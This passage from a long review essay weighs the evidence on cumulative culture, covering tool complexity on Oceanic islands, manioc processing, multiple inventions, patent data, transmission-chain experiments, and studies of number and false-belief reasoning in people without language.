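| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,791 | high | 43 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | high | 33 |
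| Trobriands | 8,000 | high | 19 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | high | 40 |
| Manus | 13,000 | low | 28 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | high | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 |

Kline and Boyd reported in 2010 that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. In their data, a population ten times as large was associated with nearly twice as many kinds of tools. The correlation between the logarithms of population size and the number of kinds of tools is about 0.8. It is still about 0.7 without Hawaii, which had by far the largest population, so the pattern does not depend on Hawaii alone. Contact with other islands seems to matter too. Manus had more people than Yap or Chuuk but fewer kinds of tools, perhaps because it was more isolated, although the well-connected Trobriands had even fewer than Manus.

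Ten cases is a small sample, and several of these peoples share ancestors, so the cases are not fully independent. Causation could also run the other way, if better fishing tools fed more people.

Vaesen and colleagues, who disputed the assumptions in Henrich's model, also point to larger samples that show no effect of population size. The archaeologist Mark Collard and his co-workers found no link between population size and tool complexity in 20 hunter-gatherer societies around the world, or in 85 in western North America. In the worldwide sample, the risk of running out of food predicted tool complexity better. But among 40 societies of farmers and herders, they found that larger populations had more complex tools.

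Supporters of the theory reply that researchers shouldn't count only one group of hunter-gatherers, because a band of 300 people that marries and trades with twenty similar bands can learn from more than 6,000. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since early records seldom show who learned from whom. An island's population is easier to count than a network of bands, which may be why the data from islands fit the theory better. The field evidence doesn't settle the effect of population size, and controlled tests of group size are more informative.

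### Whether people know why their methods work

Supporters of the cultural niche hypothesis expect people to use good methods without understanding them. They often cite manioc, a South American root crop that in many varieties releases cyanide. The anthropologist Darna Dufour studied the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon, who grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and juice, boil the juice, and leave the solids to stand for a couple of days before baking them. In a later book, Henrich pointed out that boiling the roots is enough to remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness. A woman who only boiled them would save hours of work. Damage to her family's nerves or thyroid glands might take years to appear, and she would have little reason to link it to how she prepared the roots.

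This explains why a person would struggle to invent the full process by trial and error, or to improve on it safely. It does not show that the people who use the process are ignorant, since the Tukanoans know that the raw roots are poisonous. After the Portuguese took manioc to Africa, many communities there developed effective treatments, such as soaking the roots for several days until they ferment. Cyanide poisoning still occurs in Africa, but outbreaks of the leg paralysis it causes have often followed drought or war, when hungry people cut the process short.

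Fieldwork on other skills shows a good deal of understanding, though it is sometimes partial. In the 1970s the anthropologists Nicholas Blurton Jones and Melvin Konner discussed animal behaviour with !Kung hunters in Botswana. The men carefully distinguished what they had seen from what they had inferred from tracks or heard from others, and they admitted when they didn't know. Much of what they said agreed with zoologists' findings. In 2021 Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood reported that Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in their bows but not others.

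Boyd and colleagues add that adults in many societies rarely explain their methods to children and often discourage questions. But a child who hears no explanation may still work one out after years of making bows.

Copying without understanding also preserves practices that do not work. European doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years, mostly to no benefit. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe specialists who interpreted dreams for Chinese emperors over a similar period to guide decisions of state, and official reports seemed to confirm that the dreams were accurate. Boyd and colleagues accept that a tendency to follow common practice will spread bad ideas along with good ones, as long as the harm is not obvious. It is easy to reject a bow that doesn't shoot, but a useless treatment can look effective because some patients would have recovered anyway.

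A researcher can therefore go wrong by assuming that an old custom must have a hidden benefit. Boyd and colleagues suggest that chilli peppers in meat dishes protected people in the Americas from infection without the cooks knowing it. In 2021 the biologist Lindell Bromham and her colleagues tested the broader idea that hot countries use more spice because it protects against infection. They analysed 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines and found little support for it. The evidence for a hidden benefit is stronger for manioc processing, because chemists can measure the cyanide before and after.

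### Inventions made more than once

Modern inventions are much better documented. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at the idea of natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food supply.

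Such cases fit Henrich and Muthukrishna's view that inventions recombine existing ideas, and they make individual inventors look replaceable. If Bell had died as a child, someone else would have invented the telephone at about the same time.

Duplicate inventions do not mean that an invention was inevitable, however. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 368 apples are left untouched, 368 have one hand on them, and 264 have two or more. About 42 per cent of the apples that anyone reaches are therefore "multiple discoveries" by chance alone, even though more than a third of all the apples are missed. The men still need a tree with apples within reach, and in this analogy the tree is the work of earlier generations.

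Henrich and Muthukrishna also give an opposite example, the wheel, which they say appears to have been invented only once, in Eurasia, and then spread to carts, mills and clocks. But ancient Mexican potters put wheels on small clay animals, so the idea probably occurred to people at least twice. The wheel remained a curiosity in Mexico, which had no oxen or horses to pull a cart, so an inventor's insight may be of little use without the other things needed to apply it.

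Multiple invention is even weaker evidence of how much reasoning an invention takes. Thousands of people had read Malthus, and very few of them thought of natural selection. Darwin and Wallace inherited the same materials, and each had to reason from them to the theory.

### Patents and the immigration limits of 1924

If inventors depend on the ideas that reach them, they should invent less when some of those ideas are cut off. The Johnson–Reed Act of 1924 provided an approximate test by sharply limiting immigration to the United States from eastern and southern Europe. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite estimates by the economists Petra Moser and Shmuel San that patenting then fell by about two thirds in 36 fields where eastern European immigrants had been active, such as radio and polymers. Among inventors born in the United States, the fall was 62 per cent.

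These falls are relative to other fields. Suppose, as an invented example, that both groups of fields produce 100 patents a year before the law, and that afterwards the affected fields produce 60 and the others 180. Patents in the affected fields have fallen by 40 per cent, but the relative fall is two thirds, because those fields would have produced 180 if they had grown like the rest. The comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all fields equally, such as a general slump. It doesn't remove the effect of events that hit only some fields, such as radio or polymers, and the Great Depression, which began five years after the law, may have hurt some industries more than others.

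We cannot separate the effects of knowledge and ability using the lost immigrants' own patents, because when a chemist never arrives, the country goes without both. The figure for US-born inventors is more useful because the law did not change their brains or their schooling. They may have patented less because they lacked the immigrants' ideas, as the collective brain theory suggests. But they also lost colleagues, teachers and employers, and a short-staffed laboratory will file fewer patents even if its remaining staff know as much as before.

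Other American records support the same conclusion. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that people with the same surname filed more patents in counties with a greater variety of surnames, a rough measure of how many backgrounds people came from. Inventive people may have moved to such places, so the study used accidents of history, such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways, which sent immigrants to some counties and not others. Counties that received more immigrants for these reasons also had more patents from people born in the United States.

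In another study, patents per person doubled in the two decades after a railway reached a county. Railways help ideas spread, but they also let inventors sell to the whole country, which gives them more reason to pay for a patent.

An influx of experts does not always help the people already there. When Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1991, they brought results that few Americans knew. But the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in 2012 that American mathematicians in the same specialities then published less, probably because the newcomers competed with them for a limited number of university posts. Fewer of the Americans had jobs in which they could use the new results.

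## Evidence from experiments that pass a technique from person to person

Nobody recorded what Inuit kayak builders or Tukanoan cooks understood while their methods were improving. In a laboratory, researchers can follow a method as it improves and question everyone who works on it. They often use transmission chains, as in the baboon experiment. Each person stands for a generation, though a turn may last only half an hour.

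### Faster wheels without better understanding

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues reported an experiment in which students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements. A student chose an arrangement on a computer, watched the real wheel roll about a metre, and saw its speed. After five tries the next student took over, with a record of the last two arrangements and their speeds. There were 14 chains of five students, and each student's pay depended partly on how well the next one did.

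According to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the wheel's average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum possible speed was 154.

The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. The moment of inertia measures how hard it is to set the wheel spinning. Each weight adds its mass multiplied by the square of its distance from the axle. The innermost position was 6.5 centimetres from the centre and the outermost about 37, so sliding a weight all the way out multiplied its contribution by about 33. The centre of mass is the wheel's balance point. A wheel that starts with its heavy side at the top and front gets an extra push as that side falls. There is a trade-off between the two variables, because sliding a weight outwards to shift the balance point also makes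 the wheel harder to spin.

After their five tries, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in balance. The average score was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. Students in the fifth generation had much better wheels than those in the first but understood them no better, as the cultural niche hypothesis predicts.

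In another 14 chains, the students also passed on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding still barely changed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received a correct idea about inertia only, 17 received one about balance only, 6 received both and 18 received neither.

Even a correct theory could limit what students learned. Those who read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly tried compact, balanced wheels and never saw what a lopsided one would do. They did better than others on the questions about inertia but worse on those about balance. The same pattern appeared among students who had no theory but happened to try only balanced wheels, which suggests that the theories lowered scores on balance by narrowing what people tried. "They get stuck with a partially correct solution," Derex told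 Scientific American. With only two variables, the gain on one made up for the loss on the other. A bow has many more, so a bow-maker who attends to only one of them might lose more than he gains.

### Replies from Lyon and Gothenburg

The students in Lille usually kept the wheel's balance point at the centre or moved it up and forward, where it helps, and seldom tried the directions that slow the wheel down. The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin, who was not involved, told Scientific American that "learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques". Derex and his co-workers accept that the students' intuitions sped up the improvement. Their result shows that a wheel can improve while understanding stays the same, but not that it would improve if nobody understood anything about it.

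A more technical objection is that the test of understanding included an answer that was never correct. For each pair, the students could choose one wheel, the other wheel, or "no difference", which was always wrong. Someone guessing evenly among the three answers would score 3.3 on average, while someone guessing only between the two wheels would average 5, which is more than the students scored. The results therefore depended partly on how often people chose "no difference". *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how the researchers in Lyon who noticed this built their own copy of the wheel, wrote longer tests without that answer, and also tested a control group who had never used the wheel.

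This time understanding rose along with speed. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, conclude that people need technical reasoning to acquire, understand and improve techniques. They define it as a person's own, often wordless, grasp of how physical objects will behave. But the faster wheels could have caused the increase in understanding, rather than the other way around, because a student who inherits a good wheel can learn from it which arrangements work.

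In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. They asked participants in a third of the chains to explain their reasoning aloud. In another third, each person passed on their two best arrangements instead of their last two. Neither change made a noticeable difference, and speeds rose much as they had in Lille and Lyon.

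The Gothenburg team measured understanding in two ways. Scores on the wheel-pair test rose slightly but were unrelated to how fast a person's wheels were. The researchers also graded each written theory from 0 to 4, and these grades rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations. People with better theories also tended to have faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the wheel-pair test was flawed because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. They also argue that the experiment records behaviour and does not test cognition, which limits what it can reveal about how human thinking evolved.

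Their criticism of the test seems right to me, but the better theories are weaker evidence of reasoning than they appear. Every participant after the first in a chain could read the previous person's theory. The theories may have improved partly because people copied a good sentence and added to it, in which case the explanation accumulated improvements as the wheel did. The theories got worse in the fifth generation, when participants knew that nobody would read what they wrote.

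It is also unclear how far results from a wheel adjusted on a computer screen apply to tools like harpoons. Participants in Gothenburg chose their arrangements with sliders and often did not notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. Högberg and colleagues contrast this with hunters who handle bows from childhood and can feel how the wood bends. A lifetime of handling would teach people more than five tries with a slider, so the experiment may underestimate what traditional craftsmen understand. However, the wheel is much simpler than a bow, which should have made it easier to understand.

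### Technical reasoning while watching others

The dispute over the wheel comes partly from different ideas of what copying involves. According to *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, learners reconstruct a design rather than copy it blindly, using their own sense of how objects behave to fill in what they missed. If several people reconstruct the same damaged or half-seen tool, they should arrive at similar designs that work.

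Brain imaging gives this idea some support. In *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025) scanned people's brains while they watched videos of someone making a tool or, for comparison, just moving objects. Area PF, near the back of the left side of the brain, is active when people reason about how to use tools. It was also more active when participants watched someone make a tool, whether or not the person in the video was trying to teach. Videos of teaching also activated an area on the right side that helps people recognise when someone means to communicate. Bluet and colleagues suggest that a teacher's gestures direct the learner's technical reasoning to the steps that matter.

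Some videos showed only the tool at three stages of its construction, without anyone working on it. These should have required the most reasoning, because viewers had to work out what had happened between stages, but area PF was no more active than during the comparison videos. Bluet and colleagues think it more likely that their task failed to make people reason than that no reasoning is needed. Each stage was visible for only a few seconds, and viewers could not pick the tool up. The study also did not measure whether people with more activity in area PF understood the tools better.

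### Larger groups and more teachers

Passing on a skill without selection usually damages it. In *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution*, people learned to tie knots from one another in chains, and errors built up as the knots moved further from the originals. People did better with the figure-eight knot than with the sheet bend, so the loss at each step depends on the knot. This loss corresponds to *a* in Henrich's equation, which predicts that a larger pool of learners can make up for it.

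Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, tested a version of this prediction with knots and image-editing software. In some chains, each person learned from one member of the previous generation. In others, each generation had five people, who could all learn from the previous five. Image-editing skill improved over ten generations with five teachers but not with one. The knot-tying chains began with trained experts. Later generations lost some of the experts' skill, but more slowly with five teachers than with one.

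The five-teacher chains also had five learners in each generation, any of whom might do unusually well, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having several teachers from the benefit of having more people trying. Both benefits would increase with the size of a real population, but if people learned only from their parents, a larger population would bring only the benefit of more people trying.

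In 2013 Derex and other colleagues published an experiment that varied group size. Participants designed arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. They saw a demonstration at the start, and after each round they saw their teammates' designs and scores. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that most players began with designs worse than those demonstrated, but players in groups of 8 or 16 ended with designs that were as good or better. Groups of 16 did about as well as groups of 8, so the benefit of larger groups may level off.

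Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, re-analysed the same data and concluded that larger groups performed worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that results for groups and results for individuals measure different things. A larger group can do better on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that each member of a pair has a 30 per cent chance of still being able to make a net at the end, and each member of a group of 16 has a 20 per cent chance. The average person does better in the pair, but the chance that at least one person can still make the net is 51 per cent (1 − 0.7²) for the pair and 97 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁶) for the larger group.

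The effect of group size depends on how people choose whom to copy. If everyone can later learn from whoever kept the skill, the 97 per cent matters more than the lower average, because the next generation can start from the best net. The reverse is true if people rarely learn from the best net-maker.

### How a population keeps a rare idea

Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) varied this in an experiment with 3,450 people, reported in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*. Each person saw six pictures and had to put them into a hidden order. They could choose any two pictures to compare, and the two swapped places only if they were in the wrong order. People earned more for using fewer comparisons.

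Many participants found a method called selection sort. The player compares the first place with each of the other five, which leaves the right picture in first place, then does the same for the second place, and so on. This always takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons. Fewer participants found gnome sort, in which the player compares neighbouring pictures. When two pictures swap, she follows the one that moved towards the start, comparing it with each new neighbour until a pair stays put, and then returns to where she left off. Gnome sort takes 5 comparisons if the pictures are already in order and about 11 on average from a random order. But it is harder to teach, because each step depends on the result of the last and the player has to remember where she left off.

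The researchers arranged the participants into 20 populations, each with 12 generations of 15 people. The first generation worked alone. Later participants chose up to three members of the previous generation to learn from. In half of the populations, they could see those members' scores before choosing, and in the other half they could not.

| Participants | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
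| First generation, working alone | 0.33 |
| Generations 9 to 12, scores hidden | 0.43 |
| Generations 9 to 12, scores visible | 0.51 |

Only 20 of the 150 people in the first generation used gnome sort. Where scores were visible, gnome sort came to dominate 8 of the 10 populations, and more than half of the people in the last two generations used it. Where scores were hidden, selection sort dominated 9 of the 10 by the end. People could learn gnome sort from one another in both conditions, but without scores they mostly ended up with selection sort, which was easier to pass on.

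Even when people could pick the best teachers, about 65 per cent of those who tried to learn a good method from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves. The method survived because so many people tried to learn it, much as Henrich's equation predicts for a hard skill. People learned the complex methods better by watching a demonstration than by reading a description, which may be another reason the written theories in Lille helped so little.

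The experiment shows how a population can keep a good idea that few people have. It doesn't show a population producing something that no individual could, since 20 people had used gnome sort within a few minutes of seeing the problem. Even young children can make some progress on this kind of puzzle. Yang, Thompson and Kidd (2025), in *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, asked 123 children aged four to nine to sort six cartoon rabbits, hidden behind a wall, by height. The children got the order right 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent expected by chance. In about a third of the trials, their choices contained the characteristic pattern of a known sorting method. The standard was generous, because the pattern could appear anywhere in the trial, but nobody had taught the children these methods for the task.

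To copy selectively, learners must also be able to tell who is doing well. The computer displayed an exact score for every teacher, but people seldom have such information in real life, especially about methods like manioc processing.

People seem to learn much more from good examples than from bad ones. In *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* (Nakawake and Kobayashi, 2022), participants designed virtual arrowheads while seeing designs better than their own, worse than their own, or none at all. In the second of three rounds, those who saw better designs averaged 822 points out of 1,000, those who saw worse designs averaged 638, and those who worked alone averaged 626. In the researchers' simulations, simple rules for avoiding others' mistakes could raise scores, but participants gained little from the bad designs even though they studied them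 as long as the good ones. Working out a better design from a failure is harder than copying a success, and most participants did not manage it.

### Children's towers

Young children can copy a technique without building on it. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) gave four- and five-year-olds sticks and plasticine and asked them to build something as tall as possible in ten minutes. Twenty-one children worked alone, and eighty worked in eight chains of ten, where each child could see the towers of the previous two children.

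The towers did not get taller as the chains went on. The median height was 24 centimetres for the first children and 16 for the last, a difference that could be due to chance. But towers in the same chain looked more alike than towers from different chains, so the children were picking up a style from one another. An earlier study had found that children of about this age could build a stable tripod after seeing an adult's, although none of them invented one alone. The children in the chains were evidently able to copy a better tower, but they rarely saw one.

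Adults have done better than four-year-olds at a similar task. In *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, adults built towers of spaghetti and plasticine in small groups whose members were replaced one at a time, and the towers grew taller. Adults reason better, but they have also seen scaffolding, tents and pylons. Either advantage could explain the difference in results, as could adults trying harder to beat the previous tower.

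The children also saw the last two towers, good or bad, so when one child built a poor tower, the next had little to work from. They might have improved with better examples, but nobody ran the task with children choosing among many towers. The result still shows that access to other people's work is not enough to produce cumulative culture unless somebody improves the work or recognises which version is best.

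### One person against a whole chain

A rise in performance along a chain does not show that passing on results is better than working alone. Five students with five tries each make 25 tries. One student with 25 tries might also have reached 145.7 metres per hour or more, but no one in the Lille experiment had that many.

Reindl and Tennie say that researchers can give a lone learner either as much time as one member of a chain (10 minutes for the towers) or as much as the whole chain (100 minutes). The shorter time is more common, but it means ten times as much work has gone into the last tower in a chain as into the lone child's. An earlier experiment with virtual totem poles gave lone participants only as much time as a single member of a group, but Boyd told Scientific American that it "clearly shows" that the advantage of social learning over individual learning grows as the task gets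 harder.

Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, used the same totem task with 570 students in Wisconsin and gave some of the students who worked alone the longer time. Players start with six basic resources and combine up to four at a time. A successful combination produces a tool, which may be needed to make the next one, and eventually players can make an axe, cut logs and decorate them. The computer keeps a record of successful recipes, but a player who inherits the record must still remake each tool before using it.

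In the main comparison, 53 people each worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days, while in 53 chains of four people, each person worked for one session. The lone learners scored far higher. Groups of two or four, who worked at the same time and could look at one another's records, did no better than the chains. By the last session, the lone learners needed 3.2 minutes to remake their own discoveries, while chain members needed 8.7 minutes to remake what they had inherited. The lone learners had more items to remake but much more practice at making them. They may also have remembered failed combinations, which the record did not include.

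Group members wasted effort in a different way, by repeating one another's work. In groups of two, 45 per cent of the combinations a person tried were new to the group, compared with 34 per cent in groups of four. This might help explain why the groups of 16 in the arrowhead experiment did no better than the groups of 8.

How a lone learner's time is divided also matters. Another 41 students, who worked alone for a single 50-minute session, scored about the same as chains and groups that had used 50 minutes between them. These students tried about 210 combinations in the first half but only 176 in the second, probably because they were tired or bored. People who came back on another day kept up their pace.

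In the sorting experiment, Thompson and colleagues also tested lone learners for longer, giving some people 52 trials, as many as one person from each of four generations had in total. These people did better than the populations with hidden scores but worse than those with visible scores. Together, the two experiments suggest that a person working alone for longer can beat a chain that passes on whatever the last person knew, but not a population that picks out its best methods. This conclusion is tentative because the tasks were so different. The comparison was also unequal, because the lone learners had as many trials as four people in a row, while the populations drew their best methods from 15 people in each generation.

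Derex and colleagues doubt that equal time is a fair basis for comparison. Cumulative culture is supposed to produce things that one person could not make in a lifetime, and no experiment lasts that long. In some earlier group experiments, matching the total time would have meant keeping one person at the task for 640 minutes. They add that collective problem-solving is useful because it gets around the limits of one person's time. Their objection is a good one, but it also limits supporters of the cultural niche hypothesis, who cannot claim that the chains produced something beyond an individual's reach unless a laboratory can show that lone learners would fail.

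The Wisconsin results, however, show that remaking inherited items takes more time as the inheritance grows. Members of the chains spent 20 per cent of their session on this after one generation and 35 per cent after three. If the share kept rising at that rate, it would fill the whole session after about twelve generations, leaving no time to discover anything new. Real societies can delay this by dividing skills among specialists and by handing down finished tools as well as recipes, so that a carpenter can buy an axe without first learning to smelt iron.

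Even the participants who learned alone started with a lot of knowledge from other people. They already knew that an axe cuts wood and that paint goes on after carving, and the students in the wheel experiments had learned some physics at school. An experiment can withhold what other participants discovered in the past hour, but participants still read the instructions in a language they learned from others.

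## Evidence from people who lack number words, language or writing

Experimenters can't take away a volunteer's language, so they study people who grew up without number words, people who grew up without any conventional language, and people who lost their language after a stroke. Their abilities can show what language contributes to thinking, as long as we separate two roles. Language carries knowledge from one person to another, as when a mother teaches her child to count. It may also be a medium for thought within one person, as when the child mutters the numbers to keep her place. People who never learned a language miss out on both, but people who lose theirs at sixty keep much of what others taught them, so their difficulties mainly show what language does in a person's own thinking.

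### Matching objects without number words

The Pirahã are a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) asked some of them to describe a set of thread spools as it grew from one to ten, or shrank from ten to one. Everyone called a single spool *hói* when the set was growing, but some people used the word for as many as six spools when it was shrinking, so *hói* probably means something like "few". The Pirahã seem to have no word for any exact number, even one.

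In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Gordon tested the Pirahã on tasks that need exact numbers. He laid out batteries or nuts and asked people to put down the same number of batteries. Seven people took part, but most of the tests used the same four men. They were usually right with up to two or three objects. Beyond that, their accuracy depended on how much they had to hold in mind. When they only had to copy a row in front of them, they were right about three quarters of the time, even with the largest sets, of up to ten objects. In harder versions, accuracy on the largest sets fell to zero. People did surprisingly well with seven to ten objects if the spacing was uneven, probably because the gaps divided the row into twos and threes.

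Their answers matched the target on average, and for sets above three their standard deviation was about 15 per cent of the target. College students do about as well when they estimate without counting. If the errors follow a normal curve, someone estimating this way will match a target of 4 exactly about 60 per cent of the time and a target of 8 about a third of the time. Exact matching therefore starts to fail at about four objects and gets steadily worse as the number grows.

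Gordon concluded that people without number words cannot represent exact quantities of even four or five. Frank and colleagues doubted this, partly because the batteries he used in his tests may have rolled on an uneven surface. They tested 14 adults on a flat table, asking them to match a set of spools with the same number of balloons.

| Task | Correct answers | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced row of spools, in view | 54 of 56 | 96 |
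| Unevenly spaced row, in view | 50 of 56 | 89 |
| Row at right angles to the balloons, in view | 24 of 56 | 43 |
| Row hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 | 43 |
| Spools dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 | 33 |

A person can do the first task without numbers by putting one balloon beside each spool. The participants must have understood that one balloon too many would be wrong, so they had some idea of exact quantity. But they could not remember a quantity once they could no longer pair the objects off. Frank and colleagues therefore call number words a "cognitive technology" for keeping track of how many things there are.

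Researchers who later repeated the easiest task again found errors with quantities above three. They suspected that earlier lessons in made-up number words had helped the villagers in the 2008 study. So it is unclear whether people with no number words can reliably match large sets, but all three studies found that they make many errors when they have to rely on memory. The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have number words only up to about five. *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004) reports that they could compare and add large quantities approximately, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five.

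English speakers do much the same when something stops them counting in their heads. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues gave people a verbal task to do while they matched quantities, and the volunteers fell back on estimating. They had known how to count for years and lost only the use of the words during the task, so the experiment tests the role of language within one person. Language therefore has both roles in the case of number, since people receive the words from others and then think with them.

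### Deaf adults in a country that counts

The Pirahã trade without money and seldom need an exact number, so their way of life, rather than their lack of number words, might explain the results. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, in *Number without a language model*, separated these explanations by testing four deaf adults in Nicaragua who could not hear Spanish and had never learned a sign language. They communicated with family and friends through gestures they had invented, known as homesign, but they had jobs and used money. Three of the four did better than chance at all the tasks with money, such as deciding whether nine 10-unit coins are worth more than a 100-unit note.

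Spaepen and colleagues asked the homesigners to match a number of disks, or of knocks on the fist, with their own disks or knocks. They were right 93 per cent of the time with one to three items, but only 33 per cent of the time with more. With the larger sets, Nicaraguans who could hear but had never been to school were right 91 per cent of the time, and deaf users of American Sign Language 94 per cent, so neither deafness nor a lack of schooling can explain the homesigners' errors.

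Memory mattered here too. When the disks stayed in view, the homesigners were right 61 per cent of the time with the larger sets and otherwise were off by only one or two. They raised a finger for each disk and then used the fingers as a guide. None of them did this for knocks, although a tally would have helped most there because knocks don't last.

The homesigners also understood that a set has an exact size. The experimenter put some objects in a box, held up that many fingers, and then stirred the objects, removed one or doubled the number. The homesigners gave the original gesture 97 per cent of the time when the number had stayed the same and never when it had changed, though they lacked a reliable way to find the new number.

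These four adults grew up among people who count, but they apparently did not learn a method of counting from them, and none invented a general one. This is good evidence that counting is an inherited technique, although the sample is tiny. It does not prove that the technique requires words, and Spaepen and colleagues suggest that tally marks, written numerals or an abacus might also work.

Language may also affect the smallest numbers, which infants and many animals can handle without it. Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, tested 153 American children aged three to seven, 96 of them deaf or hard of hearing. In a game, the children had to notice whether one of two or three peanuts was missing. The researchers expected no effect of language, but children whose access to a first language began late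 did worse than those who had it from birth, whether the language was English or a sign language. The late learners of sign language came from poorer families on average. The researchers adjusted for family background, but the groups may still have differed in other ways.

### Knowing that someone else is mistaken

Psychologists have also asked whether people need language to understand other minds. The usual test uses a story about a false belief. A boy puts chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. Children are then asked where the boy will look for it. Most three-year-olds choose the cupboard where the chocolate is now. Older children increasingly give the correct answer, which is the cupboard where he left it.

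Nicaragua had no schools for deaf children until the late 1970s, when a school in Managua brought many of them together. The teachers had little success teaching them Spanish by lip-reading, but the children created a new sign language in the playground. Children who arrived later learned it from them and made it richer, adding signs for ideas such as thinking and knowing.

In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) followed adolescent and adult signers of a new sign language for two years. Adults who had learned its earliest form used few signs for mental states and failed a false-belief test that required little language, even though they had lived among other people for 25 years or more. Those whose language developed during the study also got better at the test. This is more convincing than a single comparison of two groups, but people who learn more signs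 also have more and better conversations, so the improvement could come from having a word such as "think" to reason with or from conversations in which other people described their own thoughts.

*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) tested four homesigners on tasks that needed almost no language. In one, the participant chose the best of three plates of biscuits and discovered that the four on the fullest plate were ceramic fakes. He then predicted which plate a newcomer would choose, and earned money if he was right. None of the four predicted that the newcomer would be fooled. They all predicted the plate with two real biscuits, so they were not guessing. A similar task with a matchbox that secretly held a key gave the same result.

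| Group | Passed the biscuit task | Passed the matchbox task |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First users of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The last row makes the result hard to interpret, because half or more of these Spanish speakers failed each task, though they had heard and spoken Spanish all their lives and must have known that people can be mistaken. Schooling, or familiarity with artificial tests, apparently matters as well as language. The homesigners did as well as the other groups when they had to work out what another person could see, so not every judgement about other people depends on language. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result among 35 deaf young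 people in Peru. All but one passed a task about a photograph that no longer matched the scene it showed, though some had almost no experience of language.

Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, objects that the failures conflict with how such people behave in daily life. Homesigners catch someone's eye before they gesture, and they repeat or change a gesture if the other person hasn't understood it. Begby argues that this requires a sense of what someone else does and does not know, and that a laboratory test should not outweigh this evidence. This is a strong objection to the claim that homesigners fail to understand other people, but it is compatible with the narrower conclusion that language helps people reason explicitly about a belief they know to be false.

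### Children raised in isolation

The most famous people to grow up without language are isolated children. Genie was 13 when the authorities in Los Angeles found her in 1970. Her father had kept her shut in a bedroom for most of her life, often tied to a chair, and had beaten her for making noise. She later learned many words but little grammar, though she did well on some tests of spatial perception.

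Her case is weak evidence about language because she was deprived of so much else. She was malnourished and terrified, had seen and heard very little, and had hardly ever played. Nobody knows whether her brain was healthy at birth. Any of these could explain what she was unable to learn. The Nicaraguan homesigners are much better evidence because they had families, friends and work.

### Adults who lose language

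A stroke can destroy much of an adult's language (a condition called aphasia) and leave other abilities largely intact. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues described three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men could not reliably tell "the lion killed the man" from "the man killed the lion", but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59. They could also work out sums with brackets, where the order of operations matters as word order does in a sentence. They had some trouble with number words and did their sums with written numerals. In 2000 Varley and Michael Siegal had reported that a man with equally severe aphasia passed tests of false belief and simple causal reasoning.

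Even one such patient shows that an adult can do these things without working grammar. A patient who fails is less informative, because the same stroke may have damaged other parts of the brain that the task needs. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* found that 14 people with a disease that gradually destroys language did worse than healthy people on wordless videos about false beliefs. Those who had the most trouble repeating complex sentences tended to do worst. But the disease can spread beyond the brain's language areas, and attention and short-term memory also helped predict the scores.

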